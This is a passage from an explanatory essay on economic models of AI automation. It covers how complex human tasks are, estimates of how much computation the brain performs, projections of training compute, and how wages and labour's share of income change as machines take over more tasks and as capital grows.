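| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.40 | 0.025 | 1.2% |
| Falling price of a given test score | 5× to 10× | 1.6 to 2.3 | 0.006 to 0.004 | 5% to 7% |
| Effective training compute, lower estimates | 12× | 2.5 | 0.004 | 7% |
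| Effective training compute, central estimates | 50× | 3.9 | 0.003 | 11% |

At a 1 percent rate of automation, the remaining share takes 69 years to halve. At 7 percent it takes about ten years, and at 11 percent about six. The choice of measure therefore matters as much as the choice of curve, and economists have not agreed on how to choose a measure.

The largest figures in the table are also the least certain. The studies that Epoch AI collected put the yearly gain in training efficiency between 1.1-fold and 300-fold once their error margins are included. They rely on small sets of models, many of which have undisclosed training compute, and on benchmarks that developers may target directly. Much of the measured gain probably comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Data on one kind of work, such as programming, may not help much with others, so the frontier may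 not advance evenly across tasks. Epoch AI also reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, which is hard to reconcile with a single g for all tasks.

Computation and efficiency may not be independent either. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a training budget of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If many improvements help more at larger scales, some of the progress that researchers credit to software depends on ever larger training runs. Effective compute would then grow more slowly if those runs stopped expanding, because growth in both computation and efficiency would slow.

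There are two reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers make up for it with more chips. The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest runs. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, the largest runs' share of the world's AI computing power would roughly double each year, which can't go on for long. A falling g would slow automation even if the distribution of tasks were exactly Pareto.

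### A measured rate of automation

The one direct estimate of λg comes from Jones and Tonetti, who define the automation rate as the fraction of the tasks still done by people that machines take over in a year. They had an AI research tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research, list the tasks that each sector needs and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines were doing. The average for American private business since 1950 is 1.7 percent a year, and individual sectors range from 1.6 percent in retail trade to 4.2 percent in computers and electronics.

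Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and they also report results with the automation rate cut in half. Their tasks are much larger than atomistic ones, and the estimate measures what machines did, which may lag years behind what they could have done. Even so, it suggests that Korinek and Suh's 1 percent is about right for the past, if a little low.

The estimate's steadiness is more informative than its level. The rate for private business has stayed around 2 percent since 1950, slowing slightly since 2000. A Pareto tail with a steadily growing frontier predicts a constant rate, whereas a bounded distribution with β at 1 predicts an accelerating one. But if the computation used to train AI had set the frontier in the 2010s, the rate should have risen to about four times its level under Moore's law. It didn't, perhaps because firms were slow to adopt AI. Computation also probably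 wasn't the main obstacle to much of the earlier automation, such as the combine harvesters that replaced farm workers, in which case the old rate is weak evidence about λ when complexity is measured in FLOP. In software, the automation rate did rise substantially, although those data end in 2017.

### What a thick tail means

A thick tail means that a large part of human work lies far beyond what machines can do, whether or not that work is valuable or prestigious. All tasks enter Korinek and Suh's production function in the same way, so one kind of step in a mathematical proof counts as much as one kind of grip on a slippery plate. In a footnote, Korinek and Suh hope that at least some of the atomistic tasks in writing economics papers are far out in the tail, but admit that this may be wishful thinking. Even if they are right, a few such tasks would barely thicken the tail. Nursing or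 plumbing would thicken it more if each contained many different steps that take enormous amounts of computation.

The remaining share also differs from labour's share of income. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, people keep about two-thirds of income while the remaining share shrinks towards zero. Jones and Tonetti count every task equally when they measure automation, because their model accounts for a task's importance through how productive people and machines are at it. The remaining share doesn't measure employment either. If machines did 95 percent of tasks, everyone could still have a job doing the other 5 percent.

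The table's λ of 0.029 implies that half of the tasks people still do are at least 25 billion times as complex as those at the frontier. The frontier would take about 70 years to reach that level under Moore's law, but less than ten if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. With that faster growth, business as usual requires a much thicker tail, with λ at 0.004. Ten years of such growth would then raise the frontier to 60 billion times its current level, but people would still do about 90 percent of the tasks they do now.

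## Whether human work has a maximum complexity

If task complexity follows a Pareto distribution with no upper limit, some tasks are billions of times as complex as anything machines can do now. Korinek and Suh don't take a position on whether such tasks exist. They model work both with and without a maximum complexity, and their argument for a maximum is that the human brain has limited computing power.

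### The finite-brain argument

The argument assumes that a brain performs a finite number of operations per second. People also work for a finite time, so any task a person completes takes a finite amount of computation. If machines can do the same tasks without using vastly more computation than the brain, they can do every human task with a finite amount of computation.

Suppose a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. An hour of thought then takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7 × 10^21, and a 40-year career takes 3 × 10^23. A career is the most computation that one person working alone can put into a task. An Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI systems, also performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. The table repeats the calculation for lower and higher estimates of the brain's speed.

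| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | Hour of thought | Working year | Career | Time one H100 needs to match a career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^21 | 1 month |
| 10^15 | 4 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^23 | 9 years |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^25 | 900 years |
| 10^21 | 4 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^29 | 9 million years |

The argument assumes that everything a brain contributes to work is computation. Korinek applies this even to emotions, creativity and intuition, which he describes as outputs of neural circuits and biochemical reactions. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) builds a growth model on a similar assumption, that computation can do all economically valuable work. In that model, wages eventually equal the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what the worker does. Someone who thinks part of human thought isn't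 computation can reject the argument for that reason.

### How much computation a brain does

The 10^15 figure comes from Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computation would be enough to do everything a brain can do.

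Carlsmith put the most weight on counting the signals between brain cells. A brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. He thought it most plausible that each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each signal's effect, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The high end would also cover fairly detailed models of what makes a neuron fire.

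A second method scales up from a part of the brain that software can partly imitate. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^10 FLOP per second to label ten images a second, about as fast as people recognize them. Scaling up from the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see, gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith called two of the inputs "very made-up": the share of the visual cortex that does something like labelling images, and how much more computation a classifier would need to match a person.

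Physics gives a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power could do no more than that many FLOP per second. The brain might not compute this way, so the limit isn't strict. Carlsmith also mentioned estimates based on how fast the brain moves information, but had not vetted them.

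He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and put the chance that they require more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. He warned that he was not a neuroscientist, and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

Later work has not produced a better estimate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's 10^15, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. Estimates in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) run from about 9 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^18. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cites a 2008 study whose estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30.

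The highest of these figures are for emulating a brain, as Zanichelli and colleagues want to do. That means reproducing its internal workings at some chosen level of detail, and nobody knows how much detail is needed. Carlsmith asked only what would be enough to do the same tasks, which is the relevant question here because an employer doesn't care whether a machine works internally like a brain. His range still looks reasonable, although more of the later estimates are above his central figure than below it.

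### Whether machines can match the brain's efficiency

Carlsmith's figure is an amount of computing power that should be enough, given the right software. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his findings, compares the problem to building a bridge when you have seen only one. The number of bricks in the old bridge is enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Evolution couldn't redesign the brain from scratch, so better designs may exist.

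In practice, though, machines may need far more computation than a brain. Epoch AI based its estimate for the hardest tasks in *GATE* on Carlsmith's figure, which comes to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for a brain running all year. It then raised the estimate to 10^24 FLOP a year because brains are known to be very efficient, and allowed for a hundredfold error in either direction.

The choice greatly affects how much work machines could do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^29 a year. At Carlsmith's figure and 2,000 working hours a year, that would match about 44 million workers. At the figure in *GATE*, it would match about 300,000 workers doing the hardest tasks. The world has about 3.6 billion workers, so even if AI could do every task, it might do only a small part of the work at first.

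FLOP counts also leave out data movement. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak arithmetic speed of computer hardware has tripled, while memory access speed has risen only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory and links between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain.

Even if human work has a maximum complexity, full automation isn't guaranteed, because the hardest tasks could take more computation than the world can supply. If reproducing a brain really took 10^30 FLOP per second, a single career would take 3 × 10^38 FLOP. In *GATE*, heat from chips limits the entire planet to about 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* argues in economic terms that if the world's computing power has a ceiling, people can indefinitely keep doing the tasks that take the most computation.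 Carlsmith's range makes a requirement as high as 10^30 FLOP per second unlikely.

### Organizations and generations

No one could design a modern computer chip or run a hospital alone. Organizations do work that would take one person many lifetimes, and each generation builds on what earlier ones learned. A limit on what one brain can handle might therefore not limit the complexity of human work.

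The atomistic task is a good answer to this objection. Ten thousand people working for ten years do about 7 × 10^26 FLOP of thinking, more than two thousand times as much as one person does in a career. But each step takes place in one person's head, and the limit applies to individual steps. The rest of the work is communication, and Korinek points out that the senses and language carry information slowly. A group's computation is therefore unlikely to be much greater than the sum of its members' computation.

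Knowledge built up over generations is a harder objection to dismiss. A machine can read whatever people wrote down, but it would have to work out the rest by watching and practising, as a surgeon's apprentice does. That would add to the resources needed to learn a task, which the finite-brain argument leaves out.

### Learning a task costs more than doing it

Carlsmith describes an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. If only the compute needed to run a system mattered, automation would already have reached the maximum complexity of human work. One H100 matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP per second, and in 2023 Korinek wrote that the leading AI systems were already close to the brain on many measures of computational complexity. Yet people still do much work that no machine can do.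 Either the brain does far more than 10^15 FLOP per second or, more plausibly, nobody has the right software yet.

Developers now get most of that software through training, so the useful limit is the computation needed to train a system that can do everything. A person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by age 30, but this is a poor guide to the training requirement because the brain starts from a design that evolution refined. *GATE* instead uses a central figure of 10^36.5 effective FLOP, about three trillion times as much, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41.

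The central figure comes from a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, that used both the human brain and evolution as reference points. Cotra drew on Carlsmith's work, and Korinek and Suh cite it, so the agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it seems. If Carlsmith is wrong about the brain, the models are all likely to be wrong in the same direction.

### Two centuries of harder work

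The case that human work has no maximum complexity rests mostly on two centuries of workers moving to harder tasks. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, a blog post by lydianottingham, relays the economist Phil Trammell's observation that many people now do narrow versions of jobs once called "scribe" or "philosopher", which used to make up less than 1 percent of tasks. A medieval observer would hardly have guessed how much work there was in that 1 percent. The post also suggests that AI could make people capable enough to take on tasks that are beyond them today.

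This is evidence that there was a lot of work above the frontier of 1800. It is much weaker evidence about how much work lies above today's frontier, because for almost all of that time machines had far less computing power than the brain. In 1976, as Epoch AI recounts in *GATE*, Hans Moravec estimated that the visual cortex was about 1.6 million times as powerful as the computers then used for vision. He expected Moore's law to close the gap in about 40 years, which turned out to be roughly right. Workers could keep moving to harder tasks because they had spare brainpower that no machine could match. This history puts a lower bound on the maximum complexity of human work, but doesn't show whether a maximum exists.

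Trammell's second reply, also given by Lydianottingham, is that firms have a reason to automate whatever people do as long as people earn high wages. An endless supply of harder tasks would not protect workers by itself, because high pay would attract investment in raising the automation frontier faster.

### How far away the limit is

A distant limit on complexity is hard to tell from no limit. Under the bounded distribution with β at 1, the remaining share of tasks falls by the same amount every year, so if the frontier will reach the hardest task in T years, the current rate of automation is 1/T of the remaining tasks per year. If the hardest task is 100 years away, that rate is 1 percent a year, the same as in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario.

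For other values of β, the starting rate is β/T, so it is also 1 percent when the hardest task is 500 years away and β is 5. If β and T keep growing in proportion, the bounded curve approaches the Pareto curve. The table shows the share of today's human work that people would still do in each case.

| Years from now | Endless Pareto tail | Hardest task 500 years away (β = 5) | Hardest task 100 years away (β = 1) |
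|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| 50 | 61% | 59% | 50% |
| 80 | 45% | 42% | 20% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% | 0% |

Twenty years of perfect data would barely separate these cases, and the available data are far from perfect. For a forecast of the next few decades, how long the frontier would take to reach a maximum complexity matters much more than whether human work has one in principle. That time depends as much on the frontier's speed as on the work.

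The training figures in *GATE* give a rough idea of the actual distance. Epoch AI put the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The next table shows how many years after that date the frontier would reach the low, central and high estimates at the growth rates discussed earlier.

| Computation needed to train for all tasks | Moore's law | 12-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
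| 10^33 | 49 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 10^36.5 | 72 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 10^41 | 102 years | 14 years | 9 years |

If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation is wrong by a factor of a hundred million, the date changes by only about five to seven years at the faster growth rates. A return to Moore's law would add decades, even with the lowest estimate. The uncertainty about the brain therefore matters less than it appears to, and less than the uncertainty about growth.

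Effective compute probably can't keep growing at the faster rates until it reaches the central estimate. By default, *GATE* caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level, a ceiling that Epoch AI describes as highly speculative. Even at that ceiling, a training run at the central estimate would take about 3 × 10^32 actual FLOP. At 2025 chip prices, finishing it within a year would require more than $300 trillion of hardware, about three times the world's annual output. Chips would have to become much cheaper first, which takes time. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year for five years and then only at the pace of Moore's law, the frontier would take about 41 years to reach the central estimate instead of ten.

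## Wages when the amount of capital is fixed

How long some tasks can be done only by people depends on the distribution of task complexity and the speed of the automation frontier. Wages for those tasks also depend on how many machines the economy has. Korinek and Suh first consider a case where the numbers of machines and people are fixed and only the frontier moves.

### When labour is scarce

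Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 people and 460 machines, and a machine does any automated task exactly as well as a person. The ratio of capital to labour, K/L, is 4.6, the starting value in Korinek and Suh's simulations. If machines can do 70 of the tasks, firms spread the machines evenly over those 70, about 6.6 to a task, and put the people on the other 30, about 3.3 to a task.

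In the labour-scarce regime, each human task gets less work than each automated task. The tasks are complements, so one more person on a human task adds more to output than one more machine on an automated task. A worker therefore earns more than a machine, and no firm would put a person on a task that a machine can do.

As the frontier rises, the same machines cover more tasks and the same people work on fewer. Each automated task has K/Φ machines and each remaining task has L/(1−Φ) people. Labour stays scarce as long as K/Φ > L/(1−Φ), or equivalently K/L > Φ/(1−Φ). The two sides are equal when Φ = K/(K+L), which is about 82 percent for K/L = 4.6.

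Now suppose machines can do 90 of the 100 tasks. If all 100 people stayed on the remaining ten, each would have ten people, while each automated task would have about five machines. An extra person would add more on the automated tasks, so firms move people there until every task has 5.6 units of work. That leaves 56 people on the ten human-only tasks and 44 doing the same work as machines. Those 44 can earn only what a machine earns. Since anyone in this model can do any task, competition brings the other 56 down to the same pay, even though no machine can do their work. This is the labour-abundant regime, in which the wage equals the return on capital.

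The threshold doesn't depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the labour-scarce regime, the wage divided by the return on a machine equals the ratio of machines per automated task to people per remaining task, raised to the power 1/σ. With 60.8 percent of tasks automated, that ratio is about 3, so the wage is about 9 times the return on a machine if σ is 0.5, and about 230 times if σ is 0.2. When the ratio falls to 1, the wage equals the return on a machine for any σ. Stronger complementarity (a lower σ) therefore raises the wage relative to the return on a machine while labour is scarce, but doesn't keep labour scarce for longer.

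### Output and wages along the way

With σ below 1, output in the labour-scarce regime is

Y = A[K^r Φ^(1/σ) + L^r (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Output Y follows the same kind of formula as in the two-task economy, with K/Φ machines on each automated task, L/(1−Φ) people on each remaining task, and a productivity multiplier A. Once labour is abundant, people and machines are interchangeable at the margin, so the formula simplifies to Y = A(K + L). Further automation then adds nothing to output unless the economy also gets more machines.

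In their simulations, Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5, A at 0.5, K at 4.6 and L at 1. Output Y is then 0.5/(Φ²/4.6 + (1−Φ)²), and the wage is 2Y²(1−Φ)². The table is calculated from these formulas.

| Automated share | Output | Wage | Return on a machine | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 91% |
| 58% | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 71% |
| 60.8% (their starting point) | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
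| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 82% and above | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

The wage peaks when machines do about 58 percent of tasks. When they do 82 percent, the wage is almost two-thirds below its peak, although output has grown by 40 percent and machines still cannot do the other 18 percent of tasks.

Korinek and Suh's starting point of 60.8 percent is slightly past the wage peak, so each further advance of the frontier lowers the wage unless the capital stock also grows. This depends on their calibration. For example, with σ at 0.2 and everything else unchanged, the wage would keep rising until about 70 percent, where it would reach 1.88, and then fall to 0.50 at 82 percent, as it does in their calibration.

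### Why the wage rises first and falls later

In the labour-scarce regime, the wage is proportional to [Y(1−Φ)]^(1/σ). Automating one more task raises output, Y, which makes the remaining human work more valuable (the productivity effect). It also lowers 1−Φ, crowding the same people into fewer tasks, which makes each person's contribution less valuable (the displacement effect). The wage rises as long as output grows by a larger percentage than the number of people on each remaining task.

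At 40 percent automation, automating one more of the 100 tasks raises output by about 2.6 percent and puts about 1.7 percent more people on each remaining task. With σ at 0.5, the effects on the wage are twice as large, so the wage gains 5.2 percent from productivity and loses 3.3 percent to displacement. At 80 percent automation, automating one more task raises output by only 0.3 percent and puts 5 percent more people on each remaining task, so the wage gains 0.6 percent from productivity and loses 10 percent to displacement.

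The productivity effect comes from replacing workers with cheaper machines, so it fades as the difference in cost narrows. At 40 percent automation, a worker costs 1.15 and a machine 0.02, so automating a task saves a great deal. At 80 percent, a worker costs 0.62 and a machine 0.47, so automating another task saves little. Machines cost more at that point because the fixed amount of capital is spread over more tasks. The displacement effect grows because each newly automated task removes a larger share of the work that remains for people.

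Labour economists used these two effects before anyone applied them to AI that can do everything. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, add a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks give people more work. From industry data, they conclude that employment growth slowed over three decades because displacement accelerated, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement and productivity growth weakened. Korinek and Suh's model has no reinstatement effect because its list of atomistic tasks never grows, so only higher productivity and more capital can offset displacement.

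The hump depends on modelling automation as a moving frontier. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also splits the wage response into productivity and displacement effects, but it models an increase in AI capital instead. The productivity effect is larger whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is below about 3, and the wage rises in the baseline case. More AI capital increases both effects in the same proportion, so the larger one stays larger. Such a model can predict that wages rise or that they fall, but not that they rise and then fall. If AI keeps taking over new kinds of work, the moving frontier seems the better description.

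### A later peak and a steeper fall

Korinek and Suh also work through a case with more machines and stronger complementarity (K = 10, L = 1, σ = 0.2). Wages appear to grow exponentially until machines do about 80 percent of tasks. They drop steeply from about 83 percent, and lose about 85 percent of their value by the threshold, where machines do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 percent.

If the wage without machines is 1, the formulas give a wage of 2.4 at 50 percent automation, 4.5 at 70 percent and 6.6 at 80 percent. The wage peaks at about 6.8, then falls to 3.4 at 88 percent and to 1 at the threshold. Labour's share of income falls from 91 percent when machines do 80 percent of tasks to 9 percent when they do 91 percent.

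People living through the rise would have little reason to worry, because each round of automation would have raised wages, and the later rounds would have raised them fastest. As automation goes from 70 to 80 percent, the wage grows by almost half. A forecaster who extended that trend would predict the highest wages at about the point where they collapse. Two centuries in which automation and wages rose together are weak evidence that wages will keep rising, because the model predicts the same record whether or not a collapse follows.

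Wages can also fall well before labour becomes abundant. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, whose work people can do remotely. AI takes over the intelligence tasks one by one, and the people it replaces move into physical work. With both kinds of capital fixed, the wage in their baseline simulation rises at first because better intelligence work makes physical work more productive, then falls because too many workers crowd into the physical sector.

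Kording and Marinescu's model keeps AI capital plentiful enough for labour to stay scarce in intelligence work, using the same threshold as Korinek and Suh. They stop the calculation at 90 percent automation because the condition fails after that. The whole wage decline happens before that point, so displacement alone is enough to cause it. But the result doesn't fully corroborate the hump, because Kording and Marinescu take their formula for the intelligence sector and the capital ratio of 4.6 from Korinek and Suh.

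The two papers place today's economy at very different points on the path. Korinek and Suh infer from labour's share of income that 60.8 percent of tasks have been automated. Kording and Marinescu use the decline of routine jobs among cognitive jobs since the late 1970s to suggest that machines had taken over about 14 percent of intelligence tasks by 2018. The first figure covers all tasks and all past automation, and the second covers only a few decades of office technology. Both come from rough proxies, so nobody can say with much confidence how close the peak is.

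In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if it also reduces the share of workers in intelligence jobs. A stable share would therefore be reassuring, while a falling one would be a warning sign but not proof that wages are about to drop.

### How far and how suddenly wages can fall

In Korinek and Suh's calibrated example, the wage ends at 0.50, which is what workers would earn in an economy without machines. It cannot fall lower in this model, because people could always produce that much by themselves.

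Restrepo proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. A small group of workers who left the AGI economy and went on producing in the old way would earn their old wages. If the AGI economy paid them less, total output would rise when they left, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently.

This seems to contradict the table, in which the wage falls from 1.40 to 0.50, but Restrepo's workers start without machines, while workers in the table already rely on them. If a group in the table went back to the methods of the 60.8 percent economy, they would pay 0.50 to rent each machine instead of 0.16, which would leave them a wage of 0.50. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production needs other limited resources, and machines are such a resource when capital is fixed. His floor therefore protects today's workers less than it seems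 to.

The fall in wages is smooth in Korinek and Suh's baseline model because a displaced worker can take up any remaining task. In Restrepo's model, workers can specialize. If machines take over each task as soon as an algorithm can do it, the wage for a skill drops suddenly when the last task that uses it is automated. Different occupations would reach this drop at different times, so the average wage might decline gradually while one group after another lost most of its pay.

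Korinek and Suh's snapshot also assumes that firms can move machines freely between tasks. In an extension, they consider capital that works only for the task it was built for. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a batch of new tasks, people keep doing them at the same wage at first, because nobody has yet built the computers to take over. The wage falls as the computers arrive, until no one does those tasks by hand, and then starts to rise again as firms build more computers. The snapshot therefore probably exaggerates how quickly a breakthrough would lower wages.

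### Why an endless tail is not enough

With capital fixed, a Pareto tail can't prevent wages from collapsing. The frontier never reaches the end of the tail, but wages collapse once it reaches 82 percent of tasks. It starts at 60.8 percent, so the share of tasks beyond it has to shrink from 39.2 to 17.9 percent. This takes about 79 years at the business-as-usual rate of 1 percent a year. It takes 11 years at 7 percent a year, the rate implied by the lower estimates of growth in effective compute if the tail is unchanged. In the baseline AGI scenario, which has a bounded distribution, the frontier passes 82 percent after a similar time, 10.9 years.

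More capital raises the threshold, whether the economy builds more machines or makes each machine do more work. If every machine in the example did ten times as much work, K/L would be 46 and labour would stay scarce until machines could do 98 percent of tasks. Once machines can do nearly all tasks, each halving of the share they cannot do roughly doubles the capital per person needed to keep labour scarce. When machines can do 99 percent of tasks, the economy needs more than 99 units per person, over twenty times the starting amount.

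## Wages when capital can grow: the race between automation and investment

If the number of machines never changed, wages in Korinek and Suh's example would collapse once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. But automation also raises the return on capital, so households invest more, and the extra machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and with a Pareto tail either can outpace the other.

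### How saving pulls the wage up

In the simulations, a single household represents everyone in the economy. It owns all the capital, does all the human work, and decides how much output to consume and how much to invest. Its consumption grows at the rate (R − ρ − δ)/η, where R is the return on capital. The share of capital that wears out each year, δ, is 0.10. The household's impatience, ρ, is the extra return it needs to put off consuming, and is set to 0.04. The parameter η, set to 2, measures how much the household dislikes uneven consumption over time, so a higher η makes it respond less to a high return.

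At the start of the simulations the return on capital is 0.16, so consumption grows by 1 percent a year. If machines could do 80 percent of tasks and the economy still had only 4.6 units of capital per worker, the return would be 0.47 and the household would want its consumption to grow by more than 16 percent a year. It can achieve that only by building many more machines, and each new machine lowers the return on the rest. Once the return falls to ρ + δ, or 0.14, the household no longer gains by adding to the stock.

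Korinek and Suh use this to bound the wage. It is at least what it would be if capital never grew, and at most what it would be if the household could instantly build machines until the return fell to 0.14. The table gives both bounds for their calibration.

| Automated share | Wage if capital never grows | Wage if the return falls to 0.14 | Capital per worker this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 1.40 | 1.50 | 5.1 |
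| 80% | 0.62 | 4.2 | 22 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 13.7 | 89 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 1,130 | 8,900 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | no limit |

At 90 percent automation, the limits on a worker's wage are 0.50 and 13.7, depending only on how many machines the economy has. The actual wage falls between them because machines take time to build. At 100 percent the two limits are equal, since there is no work left that only humans can do and that machines could complement. So if human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it, no amount of saving can keep the wage up.

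The race can also be measured by how much a country has to save. At the starting point, about 22 percent of output goes to replacing worn-out machines. Keeping the wage from falling requires investing a further 0.8 percent of output if people lose 1 percent of their remaining tasks each year, 4 percent if full automation is 20 years away, and 16 percent if it is five years away. These figures rise as automation proceeds. With 80 percent of tasks automated and capital still at 4.6, the 20-year path would require an extra 20 percent of output.

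### Three outcomes with a Pareto tail

With an endless Pareto tail, people's share of tasks shrinks at a constant rate, λg. The long-run outcome depends on how that rate compares with the fastest growth the household will sustain. When machines can do almost everything and labour no longer limits output, a unit of capital produces A units of output a year, and the household chooses growth of G = (A − ρ − δ)/η. With A at 0.5, G is 18 percent a year.

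Labour stays scarce only while capital per worker exceeds Φ/(1−Φ). Late in the process, this requirement grows at the rate λg, because it doubles each time the share of tasks not yet automated halves. Capital can't grow faster than G in the long run. If λg is above G, the requirement eventually exceeds capital per worker, and the wage collapses to the return on capital, here 0.50, even though there are always some tasks that machines can't do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) includes the same warning.

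If automation is slow, the tasks left to humans limit growth. Even with unlimited machines, these tasks would cap output, and with σ at 0.5 each halving of their share would quadruple the cap. Output can therefore grow at λg/(1−σ), twice the rate of automation, and machines beyond what that growth needs earn too little to be worth building. Wages grow at the same rate as output, so workers would gain from faster automation as long as λg is no more than (1−σ)G, which is 9 percent a year.

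When the automation rate is between 9 and 18 percent, it is too fast for investment to keep up fully but too slow to make labour abundant. Output grows at 18 percent a year, and wages grow at (G − λg)/σ, so wage growth slows as automation speeds up.

| Rate of automation, λg | Output growth | Wage growth | Labour share, saving fixed at 56% | Labour share, household chooses saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
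| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% | 18% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Above 18% | 18% | none, after a fall to 0.50 | 0% | 0% |

The labour share of zero at 12 percent contradicts the March 2024 text of the paper, in which Korinek and Suh state that the share converges to one in the middle case. It must converge to zero, because wages there grow by 12 percent a year and output by 18 percent with a constant workforce, which shrinks the labour share by about 6 percent a year. Where the paper's appendix derives wage growth, it correctly has capital's share going to one. The mistake probably comes from the numbering of the appendix's three possible paths for capital. The second would give a labour share of one, but the proof rules it out as contradictory.

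Wages and the labour share can therefore move in opposite directions. In the middle case, a worker's pay doubles about every six years while the labour share falls to zero. The abstract's claim that wages "may rise forever" is true in this case, but a reader could easily take it to mean that workers keep their share of income.

The two columns for the labour share differ because Korinek and Suh derive the formula behind the 57 percent from the simplifying assumption that the household always saves 56 percent of output. That rate is right for an economy where capital earns its maximum return, but under slow automation it leads to far too many machines. With λg at 1 percent, the return would be 9.2 percent a year, less than the 10 percent that machines lose to wear and tear, so no household would keep investing.

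If the household keeps choosing its saving as in the simulations, the return on capital settles at ρ + δ + η times the growth rate, or 0.18 when growth is 2 percent. Capital's long-run share of income is then (R/A)^(1−σ), or 60 percent, which leaves 40 percent for labour. Labour's share would fall slowly from today's 66 percent, to roughly 59 percent after 20 years and 49 percent after a century. Wage growth and the thresholds at 9 and 18 percent are the same either way.

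The results so far assume that workers are interchangeable and earn the same wage. In an extension, Korinek and Suh give each worker a maximum level of task complexity and assume that workers earn only what a machine earns once automation passes their maximum. If every worker has a maximum but there is no highest maximum across workers, pay could rise without bound for a shrinking group at the top while it collapses for everyone else, one group after another. A rising average wage would then be a poor guide to how most people are doing.

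### Four simulated paths

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with the same starting point, household and value of σ. In the business-as-usual scenario, the rate of automation is 1 percent a year, well below the 9 percent threshold. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, wages and capital income rise roughly together, and the labour share declines slightly.

In the baseline AGI scenario, machines reach full automation after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first. Investment keeps labour scarce for longer than the 10.9 years that scarcity would last with a fixed capital stock, and labour's share of income falls rapidly only after about year 14. Investment then cannot keep up, because keeping labour scarce would take about 25 units of capital per worker in year 18, 50 in year 19 and an infinite amount in year 20. The wage collapses to 0.50 before full automation and stays there, while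 the economy settles into growth of 18 percent a year, doubling in less than four years.

In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes five years, and the wage collapses after about three. With fixed capital it would have collapsed after 2.7 years, so investment delays the collapse by only a few months. Growth also takes off sooner in this scenario, because the shortage of people ends sooner.

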